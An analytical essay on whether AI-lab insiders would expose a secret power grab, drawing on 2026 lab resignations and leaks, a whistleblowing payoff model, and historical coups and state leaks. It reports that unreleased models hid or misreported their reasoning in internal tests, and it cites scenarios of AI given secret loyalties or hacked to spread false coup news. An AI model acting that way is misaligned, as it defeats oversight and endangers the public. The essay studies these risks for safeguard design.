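At least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, published a two-page letter in which he wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to ChatGPT's advertisements, which were visible to the public.

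In July, 1,171 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. This is by far the largest number of lab staff to have spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, but they were not defying anyone and risked very little by signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that both companies officially endorsed the petition, and that it did not ask anybody to slow down yet.

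Jacob Coxon went further when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on giving AI systems the right goals, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve the problem for AI far more capable than people. Volkswagen's head of emissions would have been very unlikely to write publicly in 2010 that the company had no plan for meeting the legal limits.

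But Anthropic's managers, unlike Volkswagen's, were not hiding that problem. paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and concludes that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about what it might do in future. He revealed no hidden wrongdoing, although the article's headline calls him a whistleblower.

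### The leak about unreleased models

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic listed its shares, Axios published *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that researchers were finding these models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

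OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

This is the most encouraging part of the record for anyone relying on insiders to expose a power grab. A lab that never releases its best models is close to what Forethought calls exclusive access, and the public learned of that possibility from people who knew about the internal debates. However, a debate among hundreds of researchers is much harder to hide than a plan among ten people, and some of the sources may not have worked at either company.

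### How much of this was secret?

| When | Who spoke | Main subject | Did they reveal anything hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 13 current and former staff | The right to raise concerns | Very little |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Anonymous insiders in 16 cases | Safety testing, child safety, government contracts | Yes |
| February 2026 | At least four people who resigned | Pressure on values, advertisements | Very little |
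| July 2026 | 1,171 staff, including leaders | The pace of AI research | No |
| September 2026 | Coxon and several colleagues | Racing and the risk of extinction | Very little |
| November 2026 | More than two dozen anonymous sources | Unreleased models | Yes |

Most people who spoke under their own names expressed opinions, while anonymous sources revealed most of the hidden facts, which concerned the companies' products and policies. None of these episodes exposed a leader's secret plan to gain power. That may be because no such plan existed, so the record can't show how staff would respond to one.

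If 4,000 people could have made the 16 anonymous disclosures, and each disclosure had a single source, lab staff leaked at a rate of about 0.004 disclosures per person per year. This rough estimate is close to the rate for the FBI's hair analysts, at which the 50-person, six-month plot would have only about a 10% chance of being exposed.

The true rate could be several times higher, because more than 30 people contributed to one of the leaks about xAI and AIWI has not published every case it found. But lab staff know many things that would interest a journalist, so the rate for any particular secret could also be much lower. A plot against the country would surely prompt more people to speak than a shortened safety test would. Still, these figures give no reason to think that lab staff leak too readily for a small group to keep a secret from the public for six months.

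A 2018 case at Google is a closer parallel than most of these leaks, because staff recognised and acted on a political harm that had not yet happened. Google was secretly building a censored search engine for the Chinese government. Jack Poulson, a researcher there, spent about a month asking for an explanation inside the company, then resigned and campaigned against the project with support from colleagues. Google dropped the project, and AIWI credits Poulson with helping to end it. The harm was easier to recognise than a power grab would be, though, because censorship was part of the product's purpose and anyone who learned what Google was building could see the problem.

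### The critics may not be there

A lab loses a potential witness when somebody resigns in protest, just as it does when somebody gets rich and retires. If a plot had begun in late 2026, for example, it would have come after Leike, Kokotajlo, Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon had all left their employers, and only Leike was known to be working at another leading lab. Companies also remove critics. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and Koch and Labenz both believe it did so partly because he had taken security concerns to the board. If outspoken people keep resigning or being dismissed, the staff who remain will be less willing to speak out, on average, than the public record suggests.

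The habit of arguing in public could even help plotters by showing them whom to avoid. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 staff would certainly expose a plot and the other 900 never would. If the leaders picked ten accomplices at random, they would have a 65% chance of including at least one of the 100. If they could identify 80 of the 100 from their posts and complaints, and picked at random from the other 920 staff, the chance would fall to about 20%.

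Leaders can't avoid critics completely, because somebody they didn't choose might come across the plot, particularly if it needed a lot of computing power or changes to a model that others use. Koch argues that a lab can only divide up its information so far, because talented researchers need to understand the context of their work. But he has also heard that OpenAI's staff share relatively little with one another, and Labenz recalls a former employee who often could not tell the person at the next desk what he was working on. An outspoken researcher in that position might be willing to expose a plot but never learn that it exists.

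Even staff who discovered a power grab might first report it inside the company. Transformer's article, written by a journalist who worked on the Snowden documents, says that whistleblowers usually go to the press only as a last resort, after raising concerns informally and then through an official channel. OpenAI's official channel runs through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. An employee who took these steps first could alert the plotters and lose weeks that a journalist might have used to check the story.

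### Would anyone still listen?

Some insiders who answered AIWI's survey worried about making minor problems sound like crises. If staff warn of catastrophe every few months and none comes, the public could stop paying attention before a real emergency.

There is little sign so far that the public is tiring of insiders' warnings. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views in 2024 and Sharma's letter drew about a million in its first two days in February 2026, while Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Fortune points out that more senior people had made much the same case at least four times since 2023, and argues that the public had become more open to it. View counts measure attention rather than belief, but a tired audience would not produce counts like these.

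The large sums that might keep staff quiet can also make them more convincing when they do speak. Labenz thinks people took Kokotajlo seriously because he had been willing to lose so much money. Coxon made a similar point about himself, telling Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so had nothing to gain from exaggerating how powerful its AI was. (He still had shares in OpenAI.)

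An insider who accused a chief executive of plotting to seize power would be making a different kind of claim from Coxon's, and would need different evidence. If the insider had only a suspicion, readers could easily mistake the accusation for another general warning about AI. That mistake would be much less likely if the insider had a copy of the order to build a secret loyalty into the AI, and the chief executive could hardly respond by agreeing with most of the accusation.

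## What if the accused may soon control the state?

An insider with a copy of that order would still have to consider what would happen if the chief executive won anyway. Whistleblowers in fraud cases rarely face this worry, because a company does not control the courts or the regulators. Tyler Shultz could write to New York officials whom Elizabeth Holmes had no power to dismiss, and a federal jury eventually convicted her. Lukasz Krupski beat Tesla in court twice. But the leaders of a successful power grab could replace the officials and the judges.

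Companies can still do whistleblowers a lot of harm. More than half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and three of the four who received death threats worked for private companies. Beri and Baker suggest that governments offer witness protection to AI whistleblowers in danger, and that those from abroad be offered S visas, which the US gives to people who help with investigations. Both depend on a government that wants to keep the witness safe, and if the accused took over that government, they could find the witness's new address in its files.

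### When speaking is worth the risk

A simple rule can show how much this matters. Suppose an insider is certain that a plot exists and must either speak or stay silent. The choice depends on six quantities:

- s is the chance that the plot succeeds if the insider stays silent.
- s′ is the chance that it succeeds if the insider speaks.
- V is how much the insider values the plot's failure.
- E is what the insider gains if the plot succeeds and they have kept quiet, such as a senior post.
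- L is the cost of having spoken if the plot fails, such as a lost job.
- K is the cost of having spoken if the plot succeeds anyway, such as prison.

Staying silent is worth (1 − s)V + sE on average. Speaking is worth (1 − s′)(V − L) − s′K. Speaking is therefore the better choice when

(s − s′)V > sE + (1 − s′)L + s′K

The left side is the benefit of making the plot less likely to succeed. The right side is the reward the insider gives up plus the two possible punishments.

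Suppose, for illustration, that s = 0.5, V = 100, E = 10, L = 10 and K = 50. If speaking would cut the plot's chance of success to 0.2, the insider speaks, because the benefit is 30 and the loss is 23. If it would cut the chance only to 0.4, the insider stays silent, because the benefit is 10 and the loss is 31. The break-even point is 0.25, so speaking is worthwhile only if it at least halves the plot's chance of success.

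The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | The insider speaks if s′ is below |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Courts stay independent whoever wins (K = 15) | 33% |
| The insider fears for their life (K = 500) | 6% |
| The insider cares twice as much about stopping the plot (V = 200) | 35% |
| The insider expects to suffer even if they keep quiet (E = −40) | 43% |

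The second row is closest to a fraud, where the worst outcome for a whistleblower is usually a ruined career. Raising K from 15 to 50 makes the insider harder to persuade, but caring twice as much about the outcome more than offsets this. Most people presumably care far more about who governs their country than about false accounts, so the power of the accused need not make silence more likely overall. Silence probably would become more likely if the insider expected the new rulers to kill people, because K has no natural upper limit and a large enough K outweighs almost any sense of duty.

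### If silence isn't safe either

A threat to punish people who speak has little effect on someone who expects to suffer anyway. In the last row of the table, the insider thinks the new regime would treat them badly whatever they did. This insider speaks even if doing so would cut the plot's chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.4, because the benefit of 10 now exceeds the harm of 6.

Lab staff could have good reason to think this way. Forethought warns that a coup leader could replace even their closest allies with AI systems once the coup was over. Outspoken critics of the lab would have more to fear, as would anyone who had already complained to a manager. An employee who has complained can't go back to being unnoticed by the leaders, so even a cautious internal complaint could make a later report to outsiders more attractive.

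Plotters would therefore want staff to fear speaking out and to feel safe keeping quiet. Making them feel safe might be harder, because staff would have good reason to doubt that the new rulers would keep their promises. If staff believed the promises anyway, fear would keep them quiet. Nobody has tested how people weigh such promises in a situation like this one.

### Too early, then too late

The insider's best choice would also change as the plot developed, because speaking would become less effective and much more dangerous. Suppose that early on the plot has a 30% chance of success, which speaking would cut to 5%. With the original values of V, E, L and K, the benefit of speaking is 25 and the cost is 15. Near the end, the plot has a 90% chance of success, which speaking would cut only to 80%. The benefit falls to 10 and the cost rises to 51, mostly because the insider would probably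 face the new rulers' revenge.

But an insider may also stay silent because they see little point in losing a job to prevent something that will probably never happen. On these numbers, silence is the better choice if the plot's chance of success is below about 11%, even if speaking would certainly stop it. People in a stable democracy, where coups hardly ever succeed, might put the chance that low for almost any plot until it was well advanced.

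Early on, the insider also can't be certain that there is a plot. If there isn't one, the insider loses L by speaking and achieves nothing. Let p be the chance that the plot is real. In the early case, speaking is worth 10 more than silence if the plot is real and 10 less if it isn't, so speaking is the better choice only if p is above 50%. At the imaginary lab, even an employee who saw every step would not have reached 50% until very late, when the chief executive delayed handing the pension and supply systems back to the government.

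An employee who reported only that the executives' records were missing would partly avoid this problem. Such a report would also put the employee at less risk than an accusation of treason, because an honest chief executive would have less reason to resent it.

### What would the others do?

The rule treats s and s′ as fixed, although both depend on what other people do. An insider's report has more effect if colleagues confirm it, and a plot is more likely to succeed if everyone expects it to.

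Soldiers face a similar problem during a military coup. According to a library's summary, *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on a study of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. The book treats a coup as a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. Officers don't want to start a civil war or end up on the losing side, so they back whichever side they think most other officers will back.

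*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach's (2017) review of Singh's book, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They considered their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers, and chose the side more likely to win. A manager at a lab might reason similarly about the careers and safety of their team.

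Coup leaders can exploit this by announcing that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing officers into believing that most of the army has joined the rebels. If enough officers believe the bluff, it comes true. Such claims can also help defeat a coup. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's side persuaded people that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off their attack on the parliament.

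The chief executive of a lab could use the same method by announcing that the board, the government and nearly all the staff supported a plan. Even if the announcement was false, it would discourage anyone who had doubts about the plan. Forethought describes a scenario with much wider reach, in which officers hack into an AI system that most of the military relies on for advice and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already over.

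### Two witnesses

Suppose two engineers know about a plot that has a 50% chance of success. If one of them speaks, managers can dismiss the report as a misunderstanding, and the chance falls only to 40%. If both speak, it falls to 10%. V, E, L and K are the same as before.

If the first engineer expects the second to stay silent, speaking brings a benefit of 10 and a loss of 31. If the first expects the second to speak, the benefit is 30 and the loss is 18. Each should therefore do what they expect the other to do. Both would be better off if both spoke, which is worth an average of 76 to each, compared with 55 if both stay silent. But neither should go first unless they are at least 64% sure that the other will follow.

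This differs from the volunteer's dilemma, in which one report is enough. Which problem the engineers face depends mostly on their evidence. If one of them has a copy of the order to build a secret loyalty, a single report may be enough, but each may leave it to the other. If they have only a remembered conversation, they need each other to corroborate it, and both may hesitate to report first.

Plotters could try to make sure that no witness had another to back them up. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an abuser who has several potential victims. If the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains from the crime, abusing one person makes the abuser less inclined to abuse another, while each victim becomes more willing to report if others do. In the model, the reports can then become almost worthless as evidence, which makes the abuser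 likely to commit the crime.

Pei and Strulovici propose lighter punishment as one remedy, but few people would want to try that for treason. Their model also fits a power grab imperfectly, because witnesses to a single plot may be able to confirm the same facts. But a chief executive who gave each suspicious task to only one engineer would create much the same problem.

### Helping witnesses find each other

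A public statement would do more to solve this problem than doubts that people share only in private. Singh stressed the importance of common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that the others know it, in an interview after the failed Turkish coup of 2016, On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. Singh gave the example of Spain in 1981, when King Juan Carlos went on television in military uniform to oppose a coup. Every officer who watched knew that the other officers had heard the same thing.

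Singh said that Twitter spreads information well but privately. It may be less private now, at least for the most popular posts. Anyone at the labs could see, for example, how widely Jacob Coxon's post had spread. A respected researcher would probably encourage other witnesses more by accusing a chief executive on X, or in front of the whole staff, than by writing to each witness separately.

Some organisations try to help people who aren't ready to speak publicly. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reports that Psst, a nonprofit, offers technology workers free legal advice and connects those with similar concerns. Workers can leave information in its digital safe without becoming full whistleblowers, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, suggests that this can spare them from having to be the first to come forward.

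A service could help the two engineers by keeping each one's report secret until the other's arrived. An engineer who reported would then risk almost nothing if the other never did, so both should report, however little they trusted each other. The service would have to be secure, and both engineers would have to know about it and use it in time. AIWI's survey suggests that few lab staff would know about it.

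### How far the comparison with coups goes

Critics doubt that expectations explain as much as Singh claims. Orbach points out that seven of the eight coup attempts Singh examines in detail took place in Ghana, and that the book leaves out every coup before 1950. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers were starting to think that rebels who had seized part of Tokyo would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down, and support for the rebels collapsed because officers regarded him as divine. Orbach concludes that beliefs about who deserves to rule can decide a coup.

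In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz raises the related objection that rebels may fail to convince anyone they have won because people already regard the government as legitimate. In a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, the plotters controlled the message but still failed when officers loyal to the government arrested them.

These objections give some reason to hope that lab staff would resist. Forethought writes that established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Lab staff in the United States would probably start with the same expectation, and the plotters would have to change it. In Turkey, rebels seized a major television station and announced that they had won, but the president spoke to the country by phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

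Military officers usually have to choose a side within hours, once a coup is public. Lab staff would have longer to think, but the power grab would still be secret, and they might not know whom they could safely ask about it.

### How threats work when reports can't be checked

An employer who wants to punish a whistleblower first has to identify them. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel study this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. In their model, an authority wants to act on a witness's reports of misconduct but can't verify them. The wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against the witness if the authority intervenes. If the authority responds too readily to reports, this threat becomes more effective and the witness stops reporting.

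Suppose a regulator inspects a lab only when an employee complains, and only one employee knows enough to complain. The chief executive warns that employee to expect punishment after any inspection. Complaining then raises the employee's risk of punishment from zero to 100%.

Suppose instead that the regulator inspects the lab 20% of the time without any complaint and follows up only 60% of complaints. Complaining then raises the risk from 20% to 60%, an increase of 40 percentage points instead of 100. The threat is also less attractive to the chief executive, because carrying it out will sometimes mean punishing an employee who said nothing.

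The drawback is that the regulator ignores 40% of complaints. That may be acceptable for a fraud that goes on for years, because there will probably be other chances to catch it, but it could be disastrous for a plot that lasts six months. A complaint would still raise the chance of an inspection by 40 points if the regulator inspected 60% of the time without a complaint and followed up every complaint. This would need many more inspectors, but employees could be sure that a complaint would lead to an inspection. Outside evaluators who worked at the lab permanently could do even better, because if they asked to see the executives' records every month, nobody could tell which request had followed a tip.

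These protections work only while the regulator can keep the employee's identity secret. If the chief executive took control of the government, they could use the regulator's files to identify everyone who had complained, including people who had been safe for years. An insider who takes that possibility seriously should prefer a channel that lets them report without giving their name.

The contents of a report could narrow down who wrote it. OpenAI uses a version of ChatGPT to look for leakers in this way, although it is unclear whether it has ever caught anyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The best evidence of a plot is also the most likely to identify the insider, because few people would have access to it. If only ten people had access to the order to build a secret loyalty into a model, the chief executive probably wouldn't need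 such a tool to find the source.

### When the government is the lab's partner

So far, the insider has been able to report to an authority that would oppose the plot. But the governments that officially receive reports about AI labs also buy AI from them and want their own country's labs to succeed.

In the United States, the government and AI companies have moved closer together. On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The task force is supposed to reach out to AI companies, consumers and public interest groups (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). Its leader, national intelligence director Jay Clayton, has experience of running an agency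 that investigates companies, as a former chair of the SEC (Combs, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, 2026).

The Commerce Department's AI safety centre, CAISSI, is meant to be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An employee who took a concern to the centre could no longer be sure that only its own experts would hear of it.

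None of this suggests that anyone in the government is helping a lab to seize power. The government also restrains the labs. Hashim and colleagues say that the task force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that the administration already requires approval before a company can release such a model. A president would be one of the main victims of a lab's power grab, so should be far keener to hear about it than the average regulator is to hear about false accounts. An insider who could convince the White House might stop the plot within days.

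An insider might not know whose side an official is on. Suppose a report to an honest official would cut the plot's chance of success from 50% to 20%, while a report to an official who is part of the plot would leave it at 50%. With the original numbers, speaking is worthwhile only if s′ is below 25%, so a one-in-six chance that the official is part of the plot is enough to keep the insider silent. An official who merely depended on the lab, and so delayed acting, could have a similar effect.

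Reporting to more than one person can solve much of this problem. Suppose two officials each have a one-in-three chance of being involved, and a report to either one alone is not worth the risk. If the insider reports to both and their chances of being involved are independent, the chance that both are involved is one in nine, which is low enough to justify speaking. This assumes that one honest official is enough for the report to have its full effect. The officials also may not be independent if they answer to the same president.

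Congress is a better second choice. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will take the majority in January, while Trump, a Republican, remains president. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report to any member of Congress. Forethought recommends that labs routinely share information about their models with legislators from all major parties, as well as with officials and outside experts. If legislators already knew what a lab's best model could do and who had access to it, an insider would have much less to explain. By contrast, the three broader AI bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, under the president.

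California's attorney general doesn't answer to the president, but state law allows officials there to pass reports on to the federal government. An insider who distrusted federal officials would have to ask what the attorney general planned to do with the report.

The hardest case would be a single national AI project run by the government, an idea a congressional commission has endorsed. Forethought imagines one, Project Prometheus, whose director replaces the human researchers with AI systems and gives them a secret loyalty. The armed forces then buy drones and tanks with the same hidden loyalty, because nobody outside the project knows enough to detect it. An employee who noticed would have to report a senior official to that official's own government, and no competing lab would have the expertise to check the claim. Forethought advises against creating such a project unless it is needed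 to reduce other risks. If a government creates one anyway, Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it.

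## Are government leaks and betrayed coup plots a better guide?

Officials have exposed secret programmes run by their own governments, and soldiers have informed on coups they were supposed to join. In several ways these people had more in common with an insider at a plotting AI lab than Erika Cheung or Volkswagen's engineers did. Criminal law backed the secrecy, and their superiors justified it on grounds of national security, which lab leaders could also cite to restrict a model to a few people. The harm usually fell on a whole population. The accused either controlled the state or had a fair chance of controlling it soon.

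Some of the evidence on ordinary whistleblowers already comes from government cases. Six of the 30 cases in Beri and Baker's sample came from intelligence work, and three concerned the NSA.

### Five people who disclosed state secrets

Daniel Ellsberg was one of 36 people who worked on the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. It showed that several presidents had misled the public about the war. Only 15 copies existed when the team finished it in January 1969. Ellsberg began photocopying it that October and spent more than a year trying to get senators to release it. He then turned to the New York Times, which began publishing in June 1971. Ellsberg later said he regretted not leaking documents in 1964, when he worked at the Pentagon and the war could still have been avoided.

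In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without a warrant. By early 2007 about 3,000 people had clearance to know about the programme. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer without that clearance, worked on ordinary wiretap applications and noticed that some cases bypassed the usual procedure. He rang the New York Times from a pay phone in spring 2004. Nearly a dozen current and former officials eventually talked to the paper, but it held the story for more than a year after the White House argued that publication would damage national security.

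Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, objected to the same programme through official channels, including congressional staff and the Defense Department's inspector general. After about four years he contacted a reporter at the Baltimore Sun, whose articles were mainly about an expensive data system that didn't work. Prosecutors treated Drake much more harshly than Tamm, although Drake had revealed less about the wiretapping.

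Edward Snowden has said that Drake's treatment helped persuade him to go to journalists instead of his superiors. He first approached a journalist in December 2012, and the first article appeared in June 2013.

Katharine Gun worked as a translator at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. On 31 January 2003, an NSA official emailed GCHQ asking for help spying on United Nations delegates whose countries could decide a vote on invading Iraq. Gun hoped exposing the request would prevent the war. She passed a copy of the email to a friend with press contacts, and The Observer published it on 2 March, 18 days before the invasion began.

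| Insider | Age of the secret at publication | From first contact with the press to publication | Who knew | Criminal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg | Over two years (the study) | About three months | 36 contributors and readers of 15 copies | Up to 115 years; a judge dismissed the case |
| Tamm | Four years | About 20 months | Up to 3,000 people with clearance | A long investigation but no charges |
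| Drake | Over four years | A few months | Unknown | Up to 35 years; pleaded guilty to a minor offence |
| Snowden | Six years (PRISM) | Six months | Unknown, perhaps thousands | Up to 30 years; charges still open |
| Gun | 30 days | About four weeks | Unknown | Up to two years; prosecutors dropped the case |

These people all described their motives as moral, and none of them stood to make money. They also acted over harm to large, mostly anonymous groups, so people can be willing to disclose without a named victim, even when the penalty is decades in prison. But they are famous because they spoke, and the table leaves out everyone who saw the same documents and kept quiet.

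The wiretapping programme allows a rough estimate of how often insiders talked. If the number of people with clearance rose steadily from zero to 3,000, they had known the secret for about 5,000 person-years by the time the story appeared. Twelve sources would then give a disclosure rate of about 0.0024 per person per year. At that rate, the plot with 50 people and six months has a 6% chance of coming out. The true rate for the first person to speak is probably lower, because some sources may have talked only because reporters already had the story, and others, like Tamm, were never among the 3,000.

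Gun's case is the closest to a power grab, because she had to act before a planned event and did so within weeks. Her great advantage was a short document that stated the request plainly. Some people still doubted it, because a member of The Observer's staff had changed the email's American spellings to British ones, which made it look like a forgery. American broadcasters cancelled interviews about it. The event was 18 days away, so a mistake like this could use up much of the time that the leak had gained.

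### What a list of coups can show

Coups offer a larger set of cases. The *Coup d'État Project*, run by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies (24%). The Cline Center previously described this last group as "thwarted conspiracies", meaning plots that somebody stopped before launch.

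One in four is not a reliable estimate of plotters' chance of betrayal, because the Cline Center includes an event only if at least two sources describe it, and a plot that its members abandoned without anyone noticing leaves no sources. If there were 1,000 such plots, the share of all plots that somebody stopped before launch would be 13%.

Other errors push the figure up. A government can invent a conspiracy to justify arresting its rivals, and researchers often have little evidence beyond the government's own claims. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* describes another list, which includes plots that officials announced or alleged.

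The share also depends on how hard researchers look. An earlier version of the Cline Center's list, which ran to 2023, had 205 conspiracies among 1,000 events, or 20.5%. The list has since grown by 161 events, many of them found by checking other researchers' lists, and its count of conspiracies has risen by 76, nearly half of the increase. This suggests that the list is still missing more conspiracies than successful coups, which are hard to overlook.

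The label also doesn't show why a conspiracy stopped. An informant may have betrayed it, the police may have been listening, or a general may have declined to join. Some plots leaked but went ahead anyway. The list is better evidence of how often warnings fail, because 880 plots were launched and more than half of those succeeded. Learning what insiders did requires looking at individual cases.

### The major who took a taxi

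On the afternoon of 15 July 2016, a Turkish major, whom the authorities have identified only as O.K., took a taxi to the headquarters of the national intelligence agency and said he had information about the army. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish major says he notified intelligence agency of possible coup attempt*, O.K. told prosecutors that his battalion commander had taken him to a car, turned up the radio and ordered him to help fly a helicopter that night in an operation to seize the agency's director, Hakan Fidan. He said the commander had told him that "a lot of blood will be shed" that night.

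O.K. left his barracks at about 1:55 p.m., reached the agency 25 minutes later and spoke to two officials at about 3 p.m. Fidan telephoned the chief of the general staff at 4 p.m. and met senior commanders at 6 p.m. The plotters had planned to begin at 3 a.m. the next day but started at around 9 p.m. that evening, reportedly because they had learned that they had been exposed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Major who notified intel agency about coup attempt suspended*. Al-Monitor's *How they blew the coup* (2016) argues that Fidan's response forced this change of plan and so doomed the attempt.

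O.K. noticed, judged and reported the plot within hours, far faster than anyone in the fraud cases. The commander's words were unmistakable, and O.K. could reach an authority that was a target of the plot. A lab engineer who had heard only that the executives no longer kept records would have neither advantage.

The plotters had also misjudged whom to trust. Turkey blames the coup on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, who denied any involvement. The commander told O.K. that he knew O.K. was "from the movement". O.K. had met Gülenists at school and had a code name, but said he had stopped attending their meetings after 2014. Lab leaders who picked accomplices for loyalty could also wrongly trust someone whose views had changed.

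His account needs some caution because he gave it a month after the coup, when a man with past ties to the movement had every reason to stress his loyalty to the state. Hürriyet Daily News' *New details on tipoff to MİT on July 15* reports that prosecutors had not yet used his statement in any indictment. The armed forces suspended him despite his warning, so informing on a coup that fails does not guarantee a reward.

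### A warning without evidence

In August 2024, months before South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December, opposition lawmaker Kim Min-seok said he had well-founded reasons to believe that the government was preparing to do so. Most people dismissed this as partisan talk, according to *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. The leader of the ruling party, Han Dong-hoon, accused the opposition of spreading false rumours and asked for "even a shred of evidence" (The Korea Times, 2024).

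Han's request was reasonable, since opposition politicians often accuse governments of terrible plans. But the episode shows that a correct warning can achieve little when nobody can publish an order or name a witness. Kim had more standing than a mid-level engineer would, yet the public could not tell his claim from an ordinary political attack.

Leaks seem to have worried the plotters in South Korea more than the public. Before the martial law declaration, the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, told people around him that information seemed to be leaking. The Korea Times' *Former defense minister warned of leaks before martial law declaration, reports say* (2024) suggests that this may have made them act sooner. In Turkey, exposure also led the plotters to launch their coup attempt earlier than planned. Haste can ruin a military operation that needs many people in the right places, but it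 might do much less harm to a plan that AI systems could carry out at any hour.

Yoon told very few people in advance. He called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the announcement, and several of them testified that he simply informed them of his decision, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. In November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the prime minister's conviction for aiding the declaration, partly because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of the plan beforehand. If even the prime minister learned of it only that evening, most officials had no chance to expose it.

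Other people may have helped without knowing the purpose. Courts have convicted Yoon over covert drone flights to Pyongyang around October 2024, which he was accused of ordering to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeal court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. Someone who launched a drone could easily have thought the flight was a normal operation against an enemy. An engineer who trains a lab's model on military data could similarly be unaware of the work's real purpose.

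Yoon announced martial law on television, so nobody needed a whistleblower to expose it. Soldiers and police surrounded the National Assembly, and Yoon ordered troops to break down its doors and drag people out. Some lawmakers climbed over walls to get in and voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later found that lawmakers could do this only because the public resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively, according to a translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). The deputy director of the intelligence service, whom Yoon had called for help, told lawmakers about the call only after the decree had failed.

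### The generals who refused and kept quiet

In Brazil, the people who helped stop the coup plot did not expose it. Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. On 7 December, the defence minister summoned the commanders of the armed forces to the library of the presidential palace, according to A Gazeta do Acre (2024). At that meeting and others, Bolsonaro presented drafts of a decree that would have kept him in power.

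The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, told police that they had refused more than once. According to Brazil Reports, Freire Gomes said he had told the president that the army would reject any "institutional rupture" and that the plan might be a crime. Both commanders said that the navy commander had offered his support. DW's *Brazil military leaders told police Bolsonaro mulled a coup* quotes Baptista Júnior as saying that a coup attempt might have taken place if Freire Gomes had agreed.

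Neither man told the public. LatinNews' *Pressure mounts on Bolsonaro as coup probe progresses* (2024) reports that Freire Gomes testified to federal police as a witness on 1 March 2024. The Supreme Court released both men's statements two weeks later, 15 months after the meeting in the library. According to The Columbian, the statements contained the first direct mentions of Bolsonaro taking an active part in the conspiracy.

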